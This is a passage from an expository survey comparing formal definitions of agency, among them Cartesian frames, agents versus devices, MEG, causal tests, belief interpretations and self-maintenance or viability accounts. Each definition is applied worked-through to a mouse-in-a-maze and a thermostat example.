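Nothing in the switch fixes the number 0.8. If we assume the smell is right 95% of the time, L becomes a belief of 0.95. If we assume it is usually wrong, L becomes a belief that the cheese is probably on the right. Virgo and colleagues accept that a system's dynamics alone can't determine which interpretation is correct. They leave open whether something outside the system could, such as its designer's intention or the reason evolution favoured it.

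The definition does not refer to the real environment, so the environment cannot settle the matter either. Even if the real cheese never moves, the switch remains consistent with the moving-cheese model and counts as a reasoner with a false model of the world. Virgo and colleagues want to allow this, because a system that reasons correctly in one place may be moved to another. They contrast their approach with the free energy principle, a theory used mainly in neuroscience, which also interprets internal states as beliefs but derives the model from the system's actual surroundings.

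The definition also does not constrain what a machine believes after an input that its model rules out. Suppose that, in the model, the cheese never moves and the smell is never wrong, so L means certainty about "left". A smell from the right then has probability zero, and both sides of the consistency equation are zero whatever the machine does next. The switch may jump to certainty about "right" and still be consistent. Virgo and colleagues compare this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction.

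Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which all its states carry the same belief, and some machines have no other. Virgo and colleagues prove that a machine with finitely many states can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some transitions are impossible. Suppose the mouse's switch goes to the wrong state one time in a million. After a smell from the left, it may end up in either L or R, so both states must carry the belief that this smell justifies. The two states therefore carry the same belief, and the switch has no information about the cheese.

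The definition is fragile because it depends only on whether a transition is possible, not on how probable it is. Real switches and brain cells make occasional errors, so under an exact test they would have no informative beliefs. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate reasoning but do not provide them.

### Adding a goal

A reasoner of this kind observes but does not act. Biehl and Virgo add actions by giving the machine an output ω(m) for each internal state m and letting the model κ(h′, i | h, a) depend on the machine's action a. They take the goal from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds a reward r(h, a) for taking action a in hidden state h.

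The best action for a belief b depends on the immediate reward and on where the action leads. The value of a belief satisfies

V(b) = max_a [ Σ_h b(h) · r(h, a) + γ Σ_i P(i | b, a) · V(b′) ],

where γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards and b′ is the belief that Bayes's rule gives after action a and input i. The optimal policy π* picks the action that achieves the maximum.

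A machine *solves* the decision problem, under an interpretation map ψ, if it meets two conditions:

- its beliefs update consistently, with its outputs as the actions, and
- ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)) for every internal state m.

Biehl and Virgo propose using "agent" to mean the machine together with the decision problem. The machine never observes the reward, which may exist only in the interpretation. The observer can assign the same belief to several internal states, so not every physical detail needs a meaning.

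Their example comes from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik. The hidden state is 1 or 2. The machine's internal state is a number m from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state is 1. The machine outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise.

Suppose the machine starts at m = 0, certain that the hidden state is 2, and outputs 1. According to the model, the hidden state is now equally likely to be 1 or 2. Input 1 has a probability of 1/5 in hidden state 1 and 3/5 in hidden state 2. If the machine receives input 1, Bayes's rule gives hidden state 1 a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The machine's update rule for this case, 15/(6m + 20) − ½, also gives 0.25 at m = 0. The table continues the run with input 2 each time.

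| Internal state m | Output | Next input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.64 | 2 | … |

Biehl and Virgo's table of rewards appears to have its signs reversed. It lists rewards of 4 in hidden state 1 and −4 in hidden state 2 for output 1, and rewards of 0 and −3 for output 2. A machine that maximised these numbers would choose output 1 when m is high, but their machine chooses it when m is low. The outputs make sense if the numbers are costs, as in Sondik's paper, whose title includes "discounted costs".

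When the numbers are costs, output 1 has the better immediate result whenever m is below 0.2, but the machine switches to output 2 at 0.1188 because the optimal policy also takes later results into account. The mix-up over signs shows that the definition can reject a specific claim about a machine's goal, because the same machine, with the same beliefs, solves the problem of minimising these numbers but not that of maximising them.

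### Contrived problems again

The definition is much less selective if the observer may choose any decision problem. Let the mouse turn left when its switch is in L and right when it is in R. With the moving-cheese model and a reward for finding cheese, turning left in state L succeeds with probability 0.8, so the mouse solves the problem. Now suppose the reward is for avoiding cheese, and the smell comes from the side without cheese with probability 0.8. Turning left in state L then avoids the cheese with probability 0.8, so the mouse solves this problem too, and looking at the switch doesn't help us choose between the two problems.

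A similar trick works for any deterministic machine with finitely many inputs. Let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's internal state, and let the reward be 1 whenever the machine gives the output it would give in that state. The machine is then always certain of the hidden state, updates correctly and receives a reward of 1 at every step. This construction adds beliefs to the utility function that rewards a policy for its own outputs.

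The consistency condition is fragile here too. A mouse with a perfect switch is an agent by this definition, but if the switch fails once in a million times, L and R must carry the same belief. An optimal policy gives the same output for the same belief, but the mouse turns left in one state and right in the other, so it no longer solves any decision problem and does not count as an agent.

### Goals and beliefs in one object

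In the two papers called *Formalising the intentional stance*, McGregor and colleagues return to behaviour. They start from a system's full policy and look for combinations of a world and a goal for which that policy is optimal. They call such a combination a *teleo-environment*. It takes in the system's actions and returns sensor values, along with a signal of success or no success that the system can't see. The goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once.

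If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, an observer may attribute the corresponding beliefs and goal to the system. McGregor and colleagues combine beliefs and goal in a single object because neither can be inferred from behaviour without the other.

Every system has at least one interpretation as a rational agent. In what McGregor and colleagues call the "doom" environment, every policy has zero probability of success, so all policies are optimal. An observer can therefore describe any behaviour as that of a rational agent in a hopeless situation.

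Unique optimality is a stronger condition. McGregor and colleagues' "no-go theorem" shows that all deterministic policies meet it and no others do. For example, if a mouse makes one turn and follows the smell nine times in ten, its success probability is 0.9 times that of always following the smell plus 0.1 times that of never following it. This average can't exceed the larger of the two, so at least one of those deterministic policies does at least as well, and the mouse's policy isn't uniquely optimal.

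If an environment is to single out a deterministic policy by punishing every departure from it, success must not become certain at any step, because the system could then do anything afterwards without lowering its chance of success. Every sensor value must also remain possible, because the system's response to an impossible value would make no difference. For example, the environment could choose sensor values at random and grant success with probability ½ at each step until the system first departs from the policy. A system that never departs eventually succeeds with probability 1, and any other system has a lower chance.

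### Updating as a theorem

The second paper, by McGregor and colleagues, defines a policy *coinductively*. A coinductive definition describes how to take an object apart one step at a time, without end, instead of building it up from a simplest case as an ordinary recursive definition does. Here, a policy consists of a probability distribution over the next output and, for each input and possible output, another policy to follow from then on.

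Two mice each turn left or right with equal probability on their first turn. One tosses a coin before every turn. The other came at random from a box in which half the mice always turn left and half always turn right. After a left turn, the coin-tosser's policy is unchanged, while the other mouse's policy becomes "always turn left". This change follows Bayes's rule, which is therefore built into the definition. McGregor and colleagues say they could have proved the same results without coinduction, but it suits their main question of how an interpretation should change as a system gains experience.

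Virgo and colleagues require beliefs to follow Bayes's rule. In the later papers, a similar rule follows from optimality. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any possible sequence of actions and sensor values, the rest of the policy is optimal for the rest of the environment, given that success has not yet occurred. This condition applies even if success has occurred. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*.

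McGregor and colleagues explain the condition with an example in which an agent needs to succeed at least once and gains nothing from a second success. With probability 0.9, the agent succeeds on the first step and enters environment X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y, where only action B brings success. The agent can't tell X from Y. Although ordinary updating gives X a probability of 0.9, B is the better choice because it makes the probability of at least one success 1, compared with 0.9 for A. The agent must therefore act as if it were certainly in Y, the only environment where its choice affects whether it reaches the goal.

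Ordinary updating works if the observer changes the goal instead. In the altered environment, success can occur only once, so A achieves nothing in X. The agent can then assign X a probability of 0.9 and still choose B. McGregor and colleagues prove that this alteration is always available and never changes a policy's probability of success. The same behaviour therefore fits either odd or ordinary updating, depending only on the goal that the observer attributes to the agent.

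### Reasoners with limits

Real systems have limited memory and computing power. McGregor and colleagues represent a limit as a restricted class of policies, and count a policy as optimal if no other policy in its class does better. The theorem on updating still holds if the class is *closed under splicing*. This means that one can follow a policy from the class through a particular history, switch to what another policy from the class would do after that history, and still have a policy in the class. The class of deterministic policies is closed under splicing, but the class of policies without memory is not, because switching at the right moment requires remembering what has happened.

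The absent-minded driver, a standard problem in decision theory, shows what can go wrong. In a simple version, a driver needs the second of two exits, but the exits look the same and she can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always exits, she takes the first, and if she never exits, she misses both. Exiting with probability ½ at each exit gives her a ¼ chance of taking the second, the best she can do.

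Her random policy is the only optimal one among policies without memory, so the theorem about deterministic policies fails for this class. The updating rule also fails. Once she has passed the first exit, an observer who applied the rule would attribute to her the belief that she is at the second, where a higher probability of exiting would be better, but she still exits only half the time.

McGregor and colleagues also give an example in which randomness is not the cause. A machine with n memory states must begin with a special output and then copy whichever of n signals it receives. One state has to produce the special output, so the machine can copy only n − 1 signals. They argue that reserving a state in this way is the best overall plan for a machine of that size. But after the first step, it does worse than a machine that copies almost perfectly and produced the special output by a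 rare accident.

### What permission can establish

Every system has some permissible interpretation, so having one isn't enough to distinguish agents from other systems. Permissibility is more useful for testing a particular attribution. For example, the mouse's switch can represent a belief about a moving cheese, but not a gradually improving estimate of a fixed cheese's location.

McGregor and colleagues see it as a strength that a system can be interpreted in more than one way. If taking the intentional stance is a choice, how to apply it can also be a choice. They study what it means to treat something "as if" it were an agent, and take no position on whether a true agent needs something more. They argue that a theory of as-if agency should cover thermostats, even if sceptics are right that a thermostat lacks some essential property.

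McGregor and colleagues' framework can't rank attributions or distinguish beliefs that are true in the same circumstances. For example, a person may believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without having considered whether the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but the two beliefs describe the same state of the jar. McGregor and colleagues think that the way a system represents a fact may help explain its delays and errors, and that capturing this would take much more mathematics.

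They suspect that bounded rationality will help to identify the better interpretations. Restricting the class of policies can't do this alone. Any deterministic policy outperforms all others in an environment that penalizes every departure from it, and this remains true when it is compared with fewer rivals. An observer would have to restrict the worlds and goals that may be attributed to the machine, for instance by favouring simple ones, and would then face the same choice of weights as Orseau and colleagues.

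## One thermostat under each definition

Writers on agency have argued about thermostats since at least the 1950s. As McGregor and colleagues recount, Russell and Norvig count even simple feedback devices as agents in their standard AI textbook, while the philosophers Hans Jonas and Fred Dretske argue that a thermostat at most behaves like one. A thermostat is also simple enough that we can apply every definition to it by hand.

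Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or hot each day. The thermostat reads the temperature and then either heats or stays off. The room is comfortable only if the thermostat heats it when it is cold and stays off when it is hot. The thermostat could follow any of four deterministic rules.

| Rule | Cold day | Hot day | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat when cold | comfortable | comfortable | always |
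| Always heat | comfortable | too hot | half the time |
| Always stay off | too cold | comfortable | half the time |
| Heat when hot | too cold | too hot | never |

A *working* thermostat follows "heat when cold", and a *stuck* one always heats. An *erratic* one takes the right action nine times in ten, at random. The problem has the same structure as the mouse's single turn in the maze, so some of the numbers are the same.

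### What it could do

If each world specifies the temperature and whether the heater is on, and the thermostat's options are the four rules, then its Cartesian frame is Garrabrant's umbrella frame C₂ with new labels. The thermostat therefore observes the temperature and controls comfort.

If the only options are "always heat" and "always stay off", the frame is C₁, so the thermostat does neither. It controls only whether the heater runs.

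If the thermostat's only option is the rule it actually follows, it controls nothing and vacuously "observes" everything, like the bystander who could only watch.

Each frame suits a different chooser. An engineer deciding how to wire the thermostat has four options. Someone who has to set the heater by hand before learning the temperature has two. The finished thermostat has one, unless we imagine it following rules it was not built to follow. The theory does not specify whether we should.

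### Goals against direct rules

Suppose we watch the working thermostat for ten days, five cold and five hot, and it is right every time. We consider two goals, comfort and discomfort. As with the mouse's ten correct turns, the formula of Orseau and colleagues gives an agent mixture of 1/11. Including discomfort doesn't change this value, because a thermostat with discomfort as its goal that always erred would behave the same way.

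For the devices, we allow any fixed probability of heating on cold days and any other on hot days, which gives 1/36, again as for the mouse. The probability of "agent" is then

(1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) = 36/47, or about 0.77.

After a single day, both mixtures give ½, so the probability of "agent" is also ½. This supports Kenton and colleagues' objection that a goal can't compress a single choice between two options.

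A different list of devices gives a different answer. Suppose the devices are the four rules in the table, each with an unknown error rate. "Heat when cold" and "heat when hot" each assign the ten actions a probability of 1/11. The two constant rules agree with the thermostat on only five of the ten days, so each gives 1/(11 × 252), or 1/2,772. The average of the four is about 0.046, which lowers the probability of "agent" to 0.67.

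More evidence hardly changes this. After a hundred correct days, the first comparison reaches 0.96, but the second never exceeds ⅔. Two of the four devices make the same predictions as the two goals, and the goals score higher only because each goal starts with a weight of ½ and each device with ¼.

The stuck thermostat achieves comfort on five days out of ten, so both goals give its actions a probability of 1/2,772. Against the first list of devices, which still gives 1/36, its probability of being an agent is about 0.01. But Abel and colleagues point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to want 20°. If "keep heating" joins the list of goals, with a weight of ⅓ for each, the agent mixture rises to

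⅓ × (1/11 + 2/2,772), or about 0.031.

This is slightly more than 1/36, and the probability of "agent" jumps to 0.52. The table shows how the results for both thermostats change as the lists change.

| Goals considered | Devices considered | Working | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort, discomfort | Any response to each reading | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Comfort, discomfort | Four noisy rules | 0.67 | 0.01 |
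| The same and "keep heating" | Any response to each reading | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| The same, "keep heating" and "stay off" | Any response to each reading | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| The same, "keep heating" and "stay off" | Four noisy rules | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, every goal has an exact counterpart among the devices, with the same weight. The two mixtures are then identical, so the probability is ½ whatever the thermostat does and however long we watch it.

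### Goals against chance

The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* needs no list of devices. For the goal of comfort, the working thermostat scores 0.69 nats, the erratic one 0.37 and the stuck one 0, the same as the corresponding mice scored for cheese. If the goal is to have the heater on, the stuck thermostat scores 0.69 and the working one 0.

These scores can depend on the weather. If the stuck thermostat is moved to a place where nine days in ten are cold, the room is comfortable nine days in ten. The thermostat's MEG for comfort is then 0.37, the same as the erratic thermostat's, although nothing about the device has changed. The working thermostat scores 0.69 in either climate.

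Measures of rarity instead depend on how often a randomly chosen rule would do at least as well. Only one of the four rules always succeeds, so the working thermostat scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The erratic thermostat also scores 2 bits, because "heat when cold" is the only rule that succeeds at least nine times in ten. Three of the four rules do at least as well as the stuck thermostat, so it scores log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits.

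This calculation counts rules, whereas Yudkowsky's in *Measuring Optimization Power* counts outcomes. Under his measure, ten comfortable days score 10 bits, like the mouse's ten pieces of cheese, and each further comfortable day adds one more bit. The score for rules stays at 2 bits however long the thermostat runs.

*How to measure optimisation power* objects to describing the measure using "random tries", since it is unclear what counts as a try. For the thermostat, it could be a random rule or a random action each day. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* assumes a default distribution over outcomes, which can represent what would happen if nobody acted. Suppose the heater stays off by default. Before we know the temperature, the default chance of comfort is ½, so a comfortable room scores 1 bit. If we know the day is hot, comfort is certain by default, so a comfortable room scores 0. If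 we know it is cold, comfort is impossible by default, so a comfortable room has an infinite score.

Kosoy's measure would give the working thermostat a score near zero, because its rule, "heat when cold", is about as short as any statement of its goal.

### Crossing the wires

If an electrician crosses two wires, so that the signal "heat" turns the heater off and "off" turns it on, the working thermostat keeps its old rule, like the thermostat wired to a cooler. Under the causal test, it is therefore an agent only together with its maker, who would have built it to follow "heat when hot" for this wiring.

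When the maker is included, changing the rule for comfort changes the rule for the signal. The arrow between these two mechanisms is terminal because comfort affects nothing further in the graph. The maker would also have no reason to adjust the thermostat if its signals did not affect comfort. The algorithms of Kenton and colleagues therefore label the signal a decision and comfort its utility.

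The result depends on what the experimenter changes. If the experimenter changed only the number of cold days, the maker would still build the same thermostat, because "heat when cold" is best in any climate. The stuck thermostat fails the test even with its maker included if a weld keeps it heating and would have formed however the maker had wired it.

A thermostat could also be built to reverse its rule after three uncomfortable days in a row. It passes the test without its maker, because it adapts to the crossed wires on the fourth day. When the wiring is correct, it never has an uncomfortable day, so ten days of records give it the same scores as the ordinary working thermostat on the measures of prediction and rarity above.

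### What the switch can be taken to believe

The working thermostat has a switch that a cold reading sets to C and a hot reading sets to H. The thermostat heats in state C and stays off in state H. To interpret it as Biehl and Virgo do, we need a model of the world. Suppose each day's temperature is independent of everything before it, including the heating, and the thermometer is always right. Then C can represent certainty that the room is cold, and H certainty that it is hot. These beliefs follow Bayes's rule, and each action is the best one for comfort given the belief. The thermostat therefore solves the decision problem of keeping the room comfortable, which makes it an agent when paired with that problem.

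As with the mouse's switch, the belief depends on how reliable we assume the readings are. If the thermometer is right with probability q, C represents a belief of q that the room is cold. Heating in that state is then best for comfort if q is above ½ and best for discomfort if q is below ½.

The stuck thermostat needs only one internal state. We can interpret it as believing that every day is cold and that the thermometer's readings are meaningless. Given these beliefs, no reading should change them, and heating is always the best way to make the room comfortable. It therefore also meets the definition, with the same goal as the working thermostat but a false belief about the weather.

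The erratic thermostat fails if its switch sometimes ends up in the wrong state, for the same reason as the mouse with an unreliable switch. Unique optimality, the stronger condition of McGregor and colleagues, uses only behaviour but gives the same results. The working and stuck thermostats satisfy it because they are deterministic, while the erratic one is not deterministic and fails.

### Three ways to be right nine times in ten

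So far, the erratic thermostat's errors have come from its switch. But a perfectly reliable switch would also leave the room uncomfortable one day in ten if the thermometer gave a false reading that often, or if the wiring to the heater reversed one signal in ten. If we draw the boundary around the switch, both faults belong to the environment.

The table compares the three cases. The probability of "agent" is based on ten days with five cold and five hot readings, the original two goals, and devices that can respond in any way to each reading. The random switch makes one mistake in those ten days, and the reliable switch makes none.

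| Source of the mistakes | Frame with four rules | Probability of "agent" | MEG for comfort | Belief in "cold" after a cold reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random switch | observes temperature, does not control comfort | 0.62 | 0.37 | no suitable belief |
| Thermometer | neither observes temperature nor controls comfort | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.9 |
| Wiring to the heater | observes temperature, does not control comfort | 0.77 | 0.69 | 1 |

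The prediction scores are higher in the last two rows because the switch's choices are the best possible given its readings and heater. MEG compares these choices with those a comfort-seeking thermostat would make in the same position, and the two match. If we drew the boundary to include the thermometer and the wiring, all three systems would be right nine times in ten, with errors occurring at random, and all three would score 0.37.

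A frame has no probabilities, so a modeller must represent an occasional fault by adding environments. If a fault can spoil every rule, the thermostat loses control of comfort, however rare the fault is. A wiring fault leaves observation intact because, whether or not the fault occurs, the thermostat can still copy any one option on cold days and any other on hot days. A false reading prevents this by making a cold day look the same as a hot one.

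### The definitions compared

The results in this table are for the original room, with comfort as the goal. The results for agents and devices use the original lists, and those for rarity are based on counting rules.

| Definition | What it needs as given | What it returns | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian frame | Options, environments and the world that results from each pair | The sets of worlds that the agent can control and observe; the same for working and stuck thermostats with the same options | What a system could bring about and what its choices could depend on |
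| Agents and devices | A boundary, a record of inputs and outputs, a model of the environment, and weighted lists of goals and devices | A probability of being an agent: 0.77 working, 0.01 stuck | Whether goals predict behaviour better than direct rules do |
| MEG | A causal model, a policy or record of behaviour, and a utility function or target variables | A number of nats: 0.69 working, 0 stuck | How much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour |
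| Rarity | A ranking of results and a definition of chance | A number of bits: 2 working, 0.4 stuck | How seldom chance does as well |
| Causal test | Variables, their mechanisms and the ability to change them | Labels for decisions and utilities: none for either thermostat alone, one of each for the working thermostat with its maker | Whether a system's rule depends on what its actions do |
| Belief reading | Internal states, their update rule and outputs, a proposed decision problem and a belief for each state | Yes or no: yes for both, with different beliefs | Whether internal states can stand for beliefs that justify the system's actions |

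## Whether agency lies in the system or in the description

Whether the thermostat counted as an agent depended on almost every choice the observer made. Adding one goal to a list raised the stuck thermostat's probability of being an agent from 0.01 to 0.52, and the working thermostat passed the causal test only when considered together with its maker. Abel and colleagues think some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because any measurement of agency needs a *reference frame*. Their opponents, many of them theorists of biology and cognition, hold that some systems are agents however anyone describes them, because they keep themselves in existence.

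### Four commitments

Both sides use nearly the same definition. Abel and colleagues take theirs largely from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009). On their definition, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and steers its experience in light of them. Abel and colleagues argue that checking any of these four conditions requires a prior commitment that the system does not supply. A reference frame consists of all four commitments: a boundary, a set of causal variables or something similar, a principle for recognising meaningful goals, and a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

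They borrow an example about the boundary between agent and environment from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person wields a stick, the stick may belong with the person or with the surroundings, depending on the activity. They also rely on *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019), which studies programs that learn to play video games. Such a program usually shrinks the screen image before a neural network processes it. We can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent. The program runs identically either way, but the choice changes some of the quantities that theorists use to judge it.

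In Jiang's simplest case, a program estimates the probability of a reward as ½. It faces two equally common situations, one that always brings a reward and one that never does. If the boundary is drawn so that the program's inputs are the same in both situations, the estimate is exactly right. If the inputs differ between the two, the estimate is wrong by ½ in each, a mean squared error of ¼.

The optimal policy can change too, as in an example from Jiang, adapted here to a maze. A mouse chooses between two corridors, each ending in a fork with cheese on one side. The cheese is on the left nine times in ten in the first corridor and half the time in the second. The mouse's eyes register the cheese at the fork, but a later stage in its brain discards this information.

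| | Boundary around the whole mouse | Boundary around the later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Information at the fork | where the cheese is | none |
| Best policy | either corridor, then toward the cheese | first corridor, then left |
| Success rate of the best policy | 1 | 0.9 |
| Success rate of "first corridor, then left" | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose the mouse always takes the first corridor and turns left. The later stage behaves optimally, but the whole mouse does not. The later stage could therefore meet a definition that requires optimal behaviour for a stated goal, even though the whole mouse would not. The last row is the same for both boundaries because, as Jiang points out, we can measure how well a fixed policy does just by running it and averaging the results.

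Choosing a boundary amounts to choosing a system, so it is unsurprising that different boundaries give different verdicts on agency. Abel and colleagues accept that this choice may seem different in kind from the other commitments, and they do not rest their case on it alone.

They illustrate the source of action by contrasting a bird flapping its wings with a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. The wall's fall is not its own action, because the energy comes from the ball and its operator. To make this precise, they use the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, whose results depend on the variables in the graph. For example, a thermometer changed from a decision to a utility depending on what the modeller left out. But some of this dependence comes from incomplete information, since a graph without the thermometer's blueprint omits a real cause that an investigator could discover. The argument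 that agency depends on the description is stronger when two graphs are both accurate and differ only in their level of detail.

The case for relativity is strongest for goals. Abel and colleagues observe that we could credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Excluding such goals requires a principle, such as a preference for short descriptions, and any such principle is a further commitment. Earlier results support them. McGregor and colleagues proved that every system has some interpretation as a rational agent, and in the interpreter problem, the choice of programming language can decide whether a system is better described as an agent or a device. Rajcic and Søgaard also concluded that goal-directedness depends on the observer.

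Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A thermostat adapts every time the weather changes if any change in output counts as adapting, but it never adapts if only a change in its rule counts. They also cite an earlier theorem by Abel and others that every policy can be classed as adaptive or not, depending on which changes matter.

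Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on a frame because each of the conditions it combines does. This shows that we need a frame to judge whether a system is an agent, but not that the answer changes from frame to frame. Their claims about causal variables and adaptation cover only some or many systems, so a mouse might still be an agent in every reasonable frame and a falling stone in none. They call their argument purely philosophical and offer no mathematical definition of a reference frame and no proof, though they suspect that the building blocks for both already exist.

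*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) comes closer to a formal frame. Its definition of an agent requires five prior choices:

- what counts as outside the system,
- which large-scale features count as objects,
- how far ahead to look for differences that the system makes,
- the time scale on which to judge whether the object is stable,
- the policy that maintains it.

The paper calls this dependence "not an arbitrary observer effect" because the choices specify what is being studied. It compares systems only when all five choices match.

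### Systems that maintain themselves

Barandiaran and colleagues agree that an observer can draw a boundary anywhere, and they think a definition of agency has to solve this problem. We may call a table, pen, lamp and computer a "workplace", but nothing holds them together except their use to us. Gravity holds a planetary system together and mechanical links hold a clock together, yet somebody still has to decide what counts as part of the clock. They think most robots are "agents" only in this observer-dependent sense. A living cell, by contrast, produces and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The philosopher Hans Jonas described an organism's identity as its own, whereas an artifact gets its identity from people.

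They also argue from regress. If a system is an individual only because an observer picks it out, the observer must also be an individual. If that requires a second observer, the second requires a third, and so on. At least one thing must therefore be an individual without an observer picking it out.

This argument works against the view that agency requires somebody to attribute it. It is weaker against Abel and colleagues, because a frame need not be a person. A passenger has a velocity relative to a train whether or not anyone on the train measures it. Likewise, a cell could be an agent relative to a particular boundary and time scale even if nobody chose them.

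The self-maintenance account is most persuasive about goals. Barandiaran and colleagues define agency as an autonomous organisation that regulates its exchanges with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. A bacterium that fails to find food dies, whereas a broken thermostat with a "goal" of 20° is unaffected if the room stays at 15°. Unlike a contrived goal, the bacterium's goal therefore has consequences for the bacterium that do not depend on how anyone describes it. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) describes agents as systems far from equilibrium in which actions replace events, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

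It is harder to say what makes such a system the source of its actions. The source of the energy is a poor test, because a gliding bird still seems to be acting when it uses the wind's energy and steers with slight movements of its wings. Another test is whether changes in the system regularly precede changes in its surroundings, but Barandiaran and colleagues argue that the usual statistical tools assume, for example, that the system's behaviour is stable over time and only weakly non-linear. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), Simon McGregor objected in 2016 that their definition is difficult to formalise.

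### Information that keeps a system going

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) turn part of this account into a calculation of how much a system's continued existence depends on the information its state carries about its surroundings. They destroy that information, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the system fares worse.

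Let x₀ be the system's state at the start and y₀ the environment's, with joint probability p(x₀, y₀). Scrambling replaces this with p(x₀) · p(y₀). Every state of the system is as common as before, and so is every state of the environment, but they no longer have anything to do with each other. Both versions then run for a time τ under the same laws. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure *viability* as negative entropy, since a living thing has to stay within a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take. The value of the information is the viability lost by scrambling:

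ΔV = S(system at τ, scrambled) − S(system at τ, actual),

where S is entropy.

They illustrate this with rocks, hurricanes and birds. Swapping rocks between fields hardly affects how many crumble within a year. Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air makes little difference to it after an hour. But birds that have hidden food and remember where will often starve if moved to a random forest. Information about their surroundings is therefore valuable to the birds, but not to the rocks or the hurricanes.

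Not all of a system's information matters for its survival. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's computer model, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle knowing which. This knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits of information. The agent can eat whenever it is within one place of the food, so it doesn't need to know whether the food is in the second, third or fourth place. Merging those three leaves 1.37 bits, which is the least information the agent can have without any change in viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this amount *semantic information*. Scrambling all the information lowers viability by 22.1 bits after five steps, because an agent that goes too long without food enters a high-entropy "death" state. In a variant where the agent moves away from food, the value of its information is negative.

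One proposal is that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information or scores highly on a related measure. The calculation doesn't require a list of goals or a utility function, so a contrived goal cannot affect the result. It also applies to any physical system, living or not.

### Choices in the viability account

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their measures depend on the system's boundary, the time scale and the initial probabilities. The thermostat shows how much the boundary matters. Suppose the working thermostat has set its switch to match the day's weather, and we look at the result at the end of the day.

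| System | Entropy, actual | Entropy, scrambled | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat alone | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Thermostat and room | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The switch is equally likely to be in either position whether or not it matches the weather, so scrambling makes no difference to the thermostat alone. If we include the room, the actual system has only two possible final states, because the room is always comfortable. After scrambling, the heater runs on half the hot days and stays off on half the cold ones, which gives four equally likely combinations of switch and room. By this measure, a thermostat therefore has no agency unless we count the room as part of the system, in which case the system has a little.

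The choice of boundary can even determine whether information helps or harms a system's survival. A honeybee that stings a bear usually dies, so its information about the bear shortens its own life. Kolchinsky and Wolpert would group this with a bacterium that swims away from food. If the system is the whole colony, the same information helps it survive.

The time scale also matters. A bird's memory of where it stored food doesn't affect whether it is alive one second later, or two centuries later, when it will be dead regardless. Kolchinsky and Wolpert recommend choosing a time scale on which information affects survival. For humans, this is between a tenth of a second and a hundred years.

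The third choice is how to measure survival. We could use low entropy, but it does not guarantee that a system remains the same thing, since humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy. We could use the probability that the system is in one of the states in which it can keep itself going, but nobody can list those states even for a bacterium. We could also use the system's distance from thermal equilibrium, but an open system may have no equilibrium to measure from. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist supplies the measure. They defend this measure as less arbitrary than a utility function, because it applies to every physical system and because almost any goal requires an agent to continue existing. They hope that it can eventually be derived from the system's dynamics.

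More ambitiously, they propose searching for the boundary and time scale that maximise semantic information or a related measure. Physics would then determine which systems are agents. They leave open which measure to maximise, but the choice affects the result. Suppose a hundred thermostats are in towns with unrelated weather. Each thermostat and its room have a value of 1 bit, and all hundred with their rooms have a combined value of 100 bits. A search for the highest value would therefore return all hundred as one agent. Dividing the value by the amount of information the system has gives 1 however many thermostats we include, so a search based on this ratio could not choose between a single thermostat and the whole group.

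### Boundaries from probability

A *Markov blanket* is another candidate for a natural boundary. It is a set of variables B that screens off what is inside, I, from what is outside, O:

P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) · P(O | B).

Once we know the state of the Markov blanket B, we learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. The usual example is a cell's membrane. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed the free energy principle, used Markov blankets to define the boundaries of living things, and Abel and colleagues mention them as one way to formalise the boundary in a frame.

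Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) object that a blanket belongs to the model and not to the thing modelled. In one model of the thermostat, the weather affects the thermometer, the thermometer sets the switch, the switch controls the heater, and the heater and the weather together determine the room's temperature. The switch's blanket then consists of the thermometer and the heater. If the modeller leaves out the thermometer and draws an arrow directly from the weather to the switch, the blanket consists of the weather and the heater. The weather is now part of the boundary, although nothing physical has changed. The weather also has a blanket in the first model, consisting of the thermometer, the heater and the room, so having a blanket does not distinguish agents from anything else.

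Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, also points out that a blanket at one moment does not determine which blanket at the next moment belongs to the same thing. The match is usually obvious, but not when two similar things collide. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. If two gliders collide and one emerges, we cannot tell which of the two it is by examining each moment separately.

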